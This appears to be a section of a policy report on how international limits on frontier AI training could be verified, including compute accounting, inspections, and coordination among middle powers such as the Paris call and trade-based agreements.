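| Research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Detecting new methods that need much less compute |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint control of a data centre's gates as highly feasible within two years, because the fences and cameras are already in place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would limit inspections to the largest clusters. Inspectors could check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring, and would learn little about the models.

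Checking a training run is harder. In one method, the developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose a stretch of the training at random, rerun it on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. They then use power meters to estimate whether the declared runs account for all the work the chips have done. An operator could cheat by preparing data that make a false record look genuine, and researchers do not yet have reliable tests for this.

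The meters would also have to be very accurate. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, assuming that it reaches 40% of its maximum speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a data centre with 10,000 of them could perform:

10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is only about 3% of that. If the inspectors' estimate were off by more than 3%, the operator could hide a forbidden run among permitted work. An undeclared site would also be a problem, because 1,000 of these chips would reach the limit in 29 days, compared with almost eight years for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A high limit is much easier to verify but allows more dangerous models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months.

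OpenAI has proposed limits based on capability instead. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company called for developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before they build a more powerful one. One of the common measures would be perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. To check such a limit, a foreign inspector would need access to the model, which developers want to protect above all.

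### Is a ban worth the cost?

*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges states not to wait for another warning. The MIRI paper nevertheless acknowledges that under its treaty the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. It also sees some risk of strengthening authoritarian governments and concedes that the political will does not exist. Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators to international inspectors partly because some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology.

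Compute limits also go out of date as methods improve, so MIRI wants to restrict research too. Governments would then have to supervise what scientists study and publish, possibly for decades, and much of this work needs no large data centre. This objection is harder to answer than the one about cost.

The paper defends these strict measures on the grounds that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify them, and that the ban would end once researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. This will persuade only governments that take the 10% seriously. Those governments would not need perfect verification, since even a moderate chance of detecting violations can make restraint worthwhile.

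### Starting with the middle powers

Middle powers are countries with some wealth and influence but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. In autumn 2026, several of them began to act together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint statement, which Britain did not sign, in which 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models.

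In November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" together with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. Switzerland was not among the first signatories, but the call remains open.

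The Paris call shows how a group without the United States can reach American developers by having them sign alongside governments. A binding agreement could go further. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's proposal that middle powers admit models to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. Members would commit to each other to apply the same conditions, and their national authorities would check the evidence. Companies from non-member countries could sell in these markets on the same terms as any other company.

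*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a much harsher agreement that builds on MIRI's verification rules. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. If a country pursued dangerous AI research, members would jointly escalate from export controls to sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.

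The economic condition is easier to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Switzerland produce well over 20% of world GDP but have only about 9% of the world's people. Adding India would raise the population share to about 27%. Without India, the group would need several other very populous countries.

India also has ties to Washington. On 15 November it signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains with the United States and eight other countries, including Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration does not forbid cooperation on safety, but these countries would have to weigh an embargo against their place in an American supply chain. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting left behind* advises liberal democracies to work with the United States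 rather than confront it, by helping it beat China and using its need for them as leverage. That might win them better access to models, but it would leave them with little influence if Washington decided to race.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a precedent for using trade to attract members. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member state eventually joined. But the protocol had two advantages that a ban on superintelligence lacks: the United States supported it from the start, and industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals.

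A more realistic agreement would have two parts. Duties to test models and share warnings would apply to the founding members immediately. Limits on development would apply only after countries with an agreed share of the world's AI computing capacity had joined. Since the United States and China have about 90% of that capacity, any share above roughly 10% would require at least one of them, so the founders would not have to limit development alone. The founders could also make joining easier by admitting American and Chinese testers as observers and promising both countries permanent seats on the governing board.

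This postpones the only part that would restrain anyone, but the early duties would be useful even if neither the United States nor China ever joined. Britain could help bring them in. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards and to make AI the main subject of its 2027 presidency of the G20, to which both countries belong.

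### Speed, coverage and strength

| Design | Speed | Coverage | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on each other's tests | Months, between willing authorities | Models that developers submit | Low; better information but no power over a developer that refuses |
| Common standards, enforced at home | Several years, perhaps a decade | Civilian developers in participating states | Moderate; higher if large markets exclude those that fail |
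| Treaty with inspections | Unlikely within a few years | Large-scale training in member states, which must include the United States and China | High, if verification works and members punish violations |
| Middle powers first | Months for promises, years for market rules | Members' markets and the companies that sign | Low at first; higher if large markets or either superpower join |

These speeds assume ordinary politics. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can make even rivals cooperate quickly. Just 17 days after the 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council obliged every state to act against the financing of terrorism. Governments could perhaps adopt limits on AI training as quickly after a disaster, but they could not develop and test the devices to verify those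 limits in that time. That work would have to start before any agreement.
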